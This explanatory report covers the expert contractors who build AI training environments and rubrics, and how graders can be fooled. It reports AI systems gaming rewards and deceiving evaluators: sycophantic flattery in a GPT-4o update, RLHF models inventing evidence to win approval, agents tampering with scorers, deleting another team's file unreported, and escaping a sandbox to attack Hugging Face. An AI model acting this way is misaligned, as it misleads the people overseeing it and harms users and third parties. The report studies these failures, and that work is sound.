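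Much of this work goes into training environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs in which a model attempts tasks and receives a grade. Barber and Denain investigated the trade in early 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group, by questioning 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of the Airbnb website with invented listings. A task consists of an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and a grader that checks the result. One simulated website or spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

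Office work is harder to simulate. In an example from 虎嗅网, a boss writes only that he wants the model to arrange a meeting with someone in Shanghai next week. The supplier has to build a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system from which the model can work out whom the boss means and when he is free. When the model sends an email, the rest of the system has to update, and everything has to reset before the next attempt. Since no program can tell whether the trip suits the boss and his guest, experts write a rubric, which for some tasks has more than a hundred criteria. For realistic material, some suppliers buy the emails and business records of bankrupt companies.

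The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work for an investigation published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some wrote rubrics, and others graded them. Some wrote ideal answers, or explained their reasoning in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. Others looked for requests the model would fail at, which one of them found much harder than it sounds. Teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers also acted out the work of an imaginary company, such as a mining firm deciding whether to build data centres. They produced a hundred or more documents, which another team used to devise tasks that the model would fail.

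The developer can keep using a task and its rubric after the expert has left, just as it can keep using a rater's past judgements. The expert doesn't see the model's later attempts and can't withdraw the rubric if he dislikes the direction training takes.

### Prices and quality control

Barber and Denain collected these prices from their interviewees and from a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm.

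| What the developer buys | Price |
|---|---|
| A typical task | $200–$2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

A supplier charges four to five times as much if it promises not to sell the same material to anyone else. Contracts often run from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter.

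One argument for paying such prices is that bad tasks waste computing power. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted that an attempt at a typical task would soon take 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, one training run would cost

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

for each task. If the developer used the task in five runs, the total would be $2,400, and it would make little sense to save money by buying a poor task for $100.

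The figure is uncertain. At the time, attempts took about 100,000 tokens, a fifth of the number assumed in the calculation. The number of attempts is also doubtful. DeepSeek made 16 per question when it trained R1-Zero, which would lower the total to $600. Erdil and his co-authors run Mechanize, which sells environments and benefits if developers believe that expensive tasks are worth buying. But their reasoning holds even at the lower figure, and from it they expect developers to turn from masses of cheap contractors to full-time experts who spend months on a project. Such experts would be harder to replace than contractors.

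For now, developers spend far more on computing power than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. The figures are for different companies, and Anthropic is smaller, but they suggest that experts could charge much more without greatly increasing the cost of training. If one company spent both sums and the price of environments doubled, its total would rise by about 5%.

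The main problem in the trade is producing more tasks without letting their quality fall, and money doesn't solve it. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is. A task has to resist a model's attempts to cheat and be difficult but not impossible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never succeeds, the supplier may have another person solve the task without help, to show that it is possible. Even a good task eventually becomes too easy to be useful, and one interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

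Faulty tasks can escape notice for a long time. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of whether models can fix software, and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%.

Mahapatra gives more weight to the shortage of experts. He says that some projects now need more than a good Python programmer, and that Mercor needs to see how that person has connected a customer-management system to a company's other tools. Both accounts can be true, since a supplier may easily find a thousand lawyers but struggle to find one who has handled a particular kind of case. But if checking is the tighter constraint, the people who organise and inspect the work have more leverage than most of those who do it.

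### Is the spending proof of dependence?

The growth has since continued. Mercor's annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion in June, and in November investors valued the company at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). The Information reported that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, had nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier. In September the Chinese company UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

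This much spending suggests that developers think the work is useful, but it doesn't show that their models would stop improving without it. A developer will buy a task if that is the cheapest way to improve a model, even if it could get a similar gain by generating tasks automatically or using more computing power. Measuring dependence requires an estimate of how much worse the model would be without the experts, and revenue figures can't provide one.

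According to 虎嗅网, developers now calculate the return on the data they buy and train models with and without a batch to see what it adds. Some have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

Suppliers' own forecasts are less reliable, because they have an interest in saying that demand will last. When Mercor announced its new funding in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its co-founder Foody (2026) claimed that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Mercor also estimates that the leading developers have obtained only 2–5% of the data they need. Nobody outside those companies can check this, and the amount they need will depend on how much the next generation of models can learn from each example.

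Mercor told investors that it expects model developers' share of its revenue to fall from 91% to less than a third by 2030, as other businesses pay for help in testing and adapting models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports this forecast in a summary of the financial documents. Developers could still spend more each year if other customers' spending grew faster.

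The forecasts also imply that experts will get a smaller share of the money. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractor pay, was 33% in the second quarter, and the company expects it to reach 56% by 2030. At that margin, contractors could receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue.

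茄子 notes that some researchers think environments could replace human feedback in certain areas. Mercor seems to be preparing for this. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that had recreated hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. People still have to design these environments, but an hour of design may support much more training than an hour of rating did.

Developers are also doing more of the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". A developer that builds its own environments avoids paying the supplier's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. In some fields, especially AI research, it already employs the experts. People familiar with DeepSeek told Huxiu (虎嗅网) that nine-tenths of its researchers work on data. In-housing takes business from suppliers, but it doesn't remove people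 from training and may give them more leverage. Employees know which model they are working on and what it is for, and they usually take longer to replace than contractors.

Data companies use AI heavily too. Foody says that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries. Those salaries don't include payments to the contractors who produce the data, which makes the comparison weaker evidence of automation. AI has taken over some of the administration, such as interviewing applicants. But Mercor still pays two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so it has not automated their expertise.

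Losing the experts would probably affect some fields more than others. Developers have many ways to get new tasks in mathematics and programming, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics might be shrinking. Developers have fewer ways to get tasks in law, finance and ordinary office work, where much of what professionals know has never appeared on the public web. Progress in those fields would probably slow if experts stopped contributing, though nobody has shown that it would stop.

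### What contractors know and can refuse

Katya, a writer who gave Dzieza a pseudonym, joined a Mercor project with hundreds of other people. Managers didn't tell her whose model she was helping to train or what the project was for, and called the developer only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started and was cancelled soon afterwards. A later project was almost identical, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to defeat the model in the same amount of time.

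Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that managers demanded more while allowing less time and lowering the pay. New recruits replaced those who couldn't keep up. Confidentiality rules made it risky for workers to compare their experiences. Those who discovered the client's identity could not reveal it to colleagues, and some workers invented code names for the projects' code names when they talked online.

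Other accounts also describe this insecurity. In an essay featured by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter named Fowler describes being hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". In an earlier dispute, workers accused the company of cutting their pay when it moved them between projects. Mercor said the change was meant to provide "greater earning stability", according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*.

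These workers would find it hard to strike. Mercor says its network includes more than five million experts, of whom about 30,000 work on its platform each week. Few of the others may suit a given task, but the company can replace most people quickly. Many workers also need the money. In a study cited by Futurism, about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance.

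Workers under this pressure can damage the product without refusing to work. A retail expert told Dzieza that managers had cut the time for each task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the software that monitored her computer and asked chatbots how to write a question they couldn't answer. Mercor forbids this, since its customers are paying for human expertise. Her case suggests that bad conditions can make quality control harder, which gives developers a practical reason to treat contractors better but doesn't give contractors any say over what the models are for.

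The suppliers are not indispensable either. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest data companies, for $14.3 billion. Other customers reportedly stopped working with Scale afterwards, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that this helped Mercor grow. Meta suspended its own work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Mercor's revenue kept growing without Meta, and Meta could turn to Scale and others. With so many buyers and suppliers, a supplier that refused to work on a dangerous model would probably lose the contract to a competitor.

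### Data strikes and other tactics

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how the public, acting together, might influence technology companies that depend on its data. The paper defines data leverage as the power that comes from this dependence. People exert it by harming a company's technology or helping a competitor's, or by threatening to do either.

The best-known tactic that Vincent and colleagues discuss is the data strike, in which people withhold data or delete data they have already provided. Deletion has little effect if the company can keep a model already trained on that data. They also discuss data poisoning (supplying misleading data) and conscious data contribution (giving data to a competitor whose conduct the contributor prefers). They note that additional data usually brings diminishing returns, so a strike by a random group may barely be noticeable.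 A strike can have more effect if it targets one kind of data or includes the most valuable contributors.

The framework was based on ordinary users, whose clicks, ratings and posts improve search engines and recommendations. Expert contractors fit the idea of a targeted strike better, because there are fewer of them and developers pay for what they know. If most of the specialists in a branch of medicine refused to write rubrics, a developer would have trouble replacing them. But they would have to organise across several suppliers, and contractors who don't know which developer they are working for cannot strike against a particular one or choose to help its competitor.

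Poisoning the feedback would be a risky substitute. Scattered errors may do too little harm to matter, and anyone caught would lose the work and might face a lawsuit. Successful poisoning could also be dangerous, because it would produce a model with a hidden fault that the developer might release anyway.

Bargaining also faces legal and practical obstacles. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns that people who produce information may hesitate to organise because competition law could treat them as a cartel. They also cannot tell a good offer from a bad one without some estimate of what their data is worth. The paper proposes joint ventures that would pool data, negotiate licences and block developers from training on the data without an agreement.

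Creative workers have already won some protection by bargaining with their employers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recounts that the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. These agreements restrict how studios use AI, but they don't prevent a writer from helping a developer train it. One screenwriter told Dzieza she had found Mercor through a recruitment link another writer posted in a Facebook group for Guild members.

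Vincent and colleagues report that in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photographs and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them. Strikers could rarely get a trained model deleted without such an order.

Businesses that own widely used software or websites can also refuse on their own. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a tool that shops for its users. A developer can build a copy of such a site for training, but a researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies are too faulty to be useful. Other businesses, such as Shopify and Stripe, have chosen to work with OpenAI on shopping. Companies like these can set conditions that an individual contractor cannot, though they will presumably use them to protect their business rather than to make AI safer.

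Governments might find data suppliers easier to control than a scattered workforce. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. In December 2026, Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two American competitors had publicly attacked Mercor for selling to Chinese clients, which Mercor says provide less than 1% of its revenue. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and seek more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The United States could restrict these sales by regulating a few companies. Chinese developers would then lose some of their expert data, at least until UniPat and its Chinese competitors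 could replace it.

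## Graders that can be fooled

People who judge a model's answers control what it becomes only if the model learns what they meant to reward. Training makes a model better at getting high scores, but a model can sometimes score well without doing what the grader was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen with human raters, reward models and answer-checking programs. So a developer can collect plenty of human feedback and still end up with a model the raters would not have wanted.

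### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its responses aimed to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

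OpenAI scores answers in training with several weighted reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

New weights can have this effect even if nobody changes an opinion. In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

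Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who spend time with each new model said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI now had two conflicting kinds of human feedback. It sided with the users and released the update. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users can press thumbs-up after a pleasant reply without wanting an adviser who always agrees with them.

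The users helped shape the model without trying to. The testers noticed that something was wrong but could only advise. People at OpenAI made the decisions when they set the weights and approved the release.

### Too much training on one score

A model can also go wrong when it is trained for too long on the same reward. When Ye and Benton trained a model to write stories, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell, while the cheap grader's kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

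In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90,000 of which were used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers had really improved.

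The simplest way to optimise is to write n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The true gain in quality then follows the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the model's behaviour from its starting point, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and a gain of 1, which is the peak. Choosing the best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of only 0.75, and with 24 million answers the gain is zero. The small reward model's own score would rise all the way.

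Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more labels improved results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance. Penalizing the language model for drifting from its starting point, as developers do in RLHF, worked much like stopping training early. The penalty did not raise the peak, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

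Random errors in the reward model would not by themselves explain the fall. In the simplest case, where the score is true quality plus noise of equal variance and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. Quality would still rise, only more slowly than the score. The fall suggests that the language model was finding answers that the reward model consistently overrates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preferences, so doing without a reward model doesn't solve the problem.

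New judgements can correct a reward model, as they did for Ye and Benton. This keeps people involved in training, as long as they can tell when the answers have become worse. Gao and colleagues' large reward model was right by definition, but human raters make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit those mistakes too.

### Convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes it harder for people to recognise errors. They used tasks with known answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

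The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on rewards that imitated human judgement. For the reading task they tried two reward models. The specialised one was built from people's verdicts on such arguments, and the general one from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models' answers. They had too few human verdicts to build a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

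The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. They judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after RLHF |
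|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because they used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

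On the reading task, the models had become better at inventing evidence and at making consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely on tests, and the programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the tests in the collection, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%.

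When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and are now old, so the error rates don't describe current systems. The programming reward was also only an estimate of how people judge, although it matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other.

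People also supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, with three to five of them judging each question without a time limit. Careful readers could therefore still find the right answer, but developers often train on quick judgements because careful ones cost more.

### AI help for human judges

Developers can give human judges AI tools to help them find errors. A model can criticise an answer, write tests for a program, break a task into smaller parts or debate another model in front of a judge. In 2024, Wen and colleagues criticised most studies of these tools for not testing them on subtle, misleading errors.

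Later work suggests that the tools help. AI assistance made Skywork's annotators more useful and helped DeepSeek's experts grade difficult proofs. But neither result shows how many convincing errors people still approved, so it is unclear whether the tools restore accuracy on such errors.

People can also have a model search for cheating and check its findings themselves. NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search the records of earlier model tests, and people checked every case of successful cheating it reported. This protects against false accusations but not against missed cases, and NIST acknowledges that there may be some.

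Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of AI agents working on research tasks, and the model found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. The company is cautiously optimistic that this review caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspection and AI judges unreliable for detecting when agents exploit loopholes. He instead plants loopholes in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This method reliably counts how often agents use the planted loopholes without needing a judge, but it misses any that nobody thought to plant.

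### Code that passes the tests

A clever argument cannot fool a program that checks answers, but the program checks only what its programmers thought to include. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared such a program with expert judgement. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of tasks taken from real problems in open-source software, in which automatic tests check whether a model has solved each task.

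METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI models and 47 written by people, without telling them which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scored models relative to that rate, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would score 50%.

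Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt, without the feedback a human programmer would normally get, and the newest dates from September 2025.

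Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular fix, so a different but equally good fix may fail it. OpenAI adds that such flaws have become easier to detect.

The models in METR's study did not have to cheat for the tests to overstate their abilities. But if a developer used the same tests as a reward, training would favour any code changes that passed, including changes no maintainer would accept.

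### Agents that cheat

An agent that can run commands and edit files has more ways to get a high score. It can look up the solution, tamper with the scoring program or ignore a restriction. Ordinary training can teach this by accident. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four flawed training environments in which models consistently learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

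The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent has to free space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

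| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's models differ by much more, from 8.0% to 62.8%, so frequent cheating does not seem to be an unavoidable result of training capable agents. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

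Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view after it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. CyberScoop reported that the institute's researchers saw no link between a model's capability and how readily it cheated, and that they suspect training methods are responsible. When a user challenged the models about the rule-breaking, they called it wrong in fewer than half of their replies. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that cheating also misleads evaluators, because a model can appear to have a skill when it has only found a way around the task.

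The damage can reach people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed its agents were involved.

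### Learning to please the grader

Cheating on a particular test may be a narrow habit. It would matter more if training taught models to care about graders in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

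In one case, a late version was asked for a random odd number and given stray data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. It reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

A single case could be a fluke, so the researchers devised a measurement. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and papers. The first copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the ordinary way. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

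grader gap = share of compact loops in the first copy's code − share in the second copy's code.

If the first copy writes compact loops 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The comparison needs both copies because a model might write more compact loops just because it has read about them.

The gap tended to grow during training. When the invented documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero. A model that another group had deliberately trained to hack its rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

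The researchers then used the method to test honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. Beliefs about what graders reward had far more influence on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did.

The evidence comes from one training run of a 2025 OpenAI model that had not yet had any safety training, so it doesn't show that released models behave this way. But it makes good test results less reassuring. A model that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty may behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading. Faisal also reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

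### Does bad grading slow progress?

Bad grading can waste training. Wen and colleagues' models became more persuasive but hardly more correct when trained with a grader that could be fooled, while rewarding correctness improved their answers. A developer that wants correct answers therefore has a reason to fix its grader.

A model can often still learn from an imperfect grader, though. In METR's study, later models passed the automatic tests more often, and the maintainers also approved more of their changes. The approval rate may have risen more slowly than the test pass rate, by about 10 percentage points a year, but METR considers the evidence for this weak. One of the Qwen models learned almost as much mathematics with 40% of its rewards reversed as with none reversed.

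Reward hacking by agents may do even less to hold back capability. An agent has to read code, plan and experiment to find a flaw in a scoring program, and these skills are useful for other tasks. Training that rewards this behaviour can probably produce a more capable model with worse habits.

Commercial pressure should correct faults customers notice, such as code that doesn't run. It will do less about a mistaken legal argument that sounds right, or flattery that people enjoy. Developers may also miss faults they are looking for. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that it had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. It is fixing or removing training environments that reward bad behaviour, but it says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

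### Who notices a bad grader?

To find out that a grader is wrong, someone has to compare its scores with another judgement, and in most of these cases people supplied that judgement. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o, maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests, and readers with enough time found the answers that hurried readers missed.

AI models can now do some of this work. They are most useful when someone has already told them what to look for, as in Anthropic's search for cheating. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy even before the GPT-4o update, so an AI grader might have caught the problem if the company had set one to look for it. People are harder to replace when a fault is new, or when it is unclear whether something is a fault. Many of the first users liked the new GPT-4o, and people had to decide what an assistant is for before they could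 treat that approval as a warning.

The people who notice such faults have little to gain by refusing to work. If OpenAI's testers had gone on strike in April 2025, the company would have lost its warning, and the training would have continued with the same rewards. The testers could have changed the outcome only if they had the authority to hold back a release. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on testers' impressions, even when user tests look good, but the company still decides when an impression is strong enough.

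## AI systems doing AI research

In most of the cases so far, the people who could redirect a model were the developer's own researchers, who chose its tasks, graders and rewards. AI systems now do part of their work. If AI systems could do all of it, a company might keep improving its models without any human judging the answers, the graders or the research itself.

### Results that need no judge

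Some research results are easy to grade. If a change to the training code makes a run finish in half the time with the same outcome, a clock is enough to show that the change helped. For pretraining, developers use the prediction loss. They set aside text that the model never trains on and calculate

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. A token with a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, so a lower loss means better prediction. An AI agent can change the training method, calculate L, keep the change if L has fallen, and try another, all without asking anyone. A benchmark with a verifier allows the same routine.

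In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He wants developers to compare their models by prediction loss.

But the loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Reasoning models account for much of OpenAI's progress in those years, but an automated researcher told only to lower the loss would have had no reason to develop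 them, so someone had to decide they were worth trying.

People also have to decide when a score is no longer meaningful, as OpenAI did when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Even the loss needs some interpretation. Models that split text into tokens differently have to make different predictions, so a lower loss for one family of models than for another may be weak evidence of which is better.

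### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed collection of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Assuming the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

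This is what one would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but people may have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) observes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model OpenAI finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human ideas, and then used computing power that it previously couldn't use well.

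The break in the trend also rests on less than a year of data. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI admits the collection of code is small. The figures therefore show that pretraining has improved quickly, but not who or what improved it.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

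METR examined that question at Anthropic, with access to the company's internal evidence. It concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

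Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Capability grows through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each used to supply half the growth, better methods alone would have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally,

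pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiments).

In a model that assumes labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same number of experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's estimate is 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 by now, because the easiest ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

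The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist doubts that AI labour explains the trend at all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, he notes that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to contribute much. Anthropic's doubling, about a year later, might reflect the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning. METR accepts that the acceleration may have had mixed causes at first but thinks AI sustains it now. The evidence for this is redacted.

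If METR is right, a shortage of computing power has not yet held back additional AI labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this to rule out the strongest claims that experiments limit progress. He still thinks the limit could take effect later, or that some discoveries may require larger training runs. In either case, whoever controls the chips could slow the research, whether people or AI systems direct it.

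### The tasks that OpenAI gives to agents

A company-wide speed-up doesn't show which parts of the work still need people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at individual tasks that the company's researchers had handed to coding agents. It estimated how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agents completed such tasks without human intervention.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that coding agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended more on the type of task than on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished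 models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

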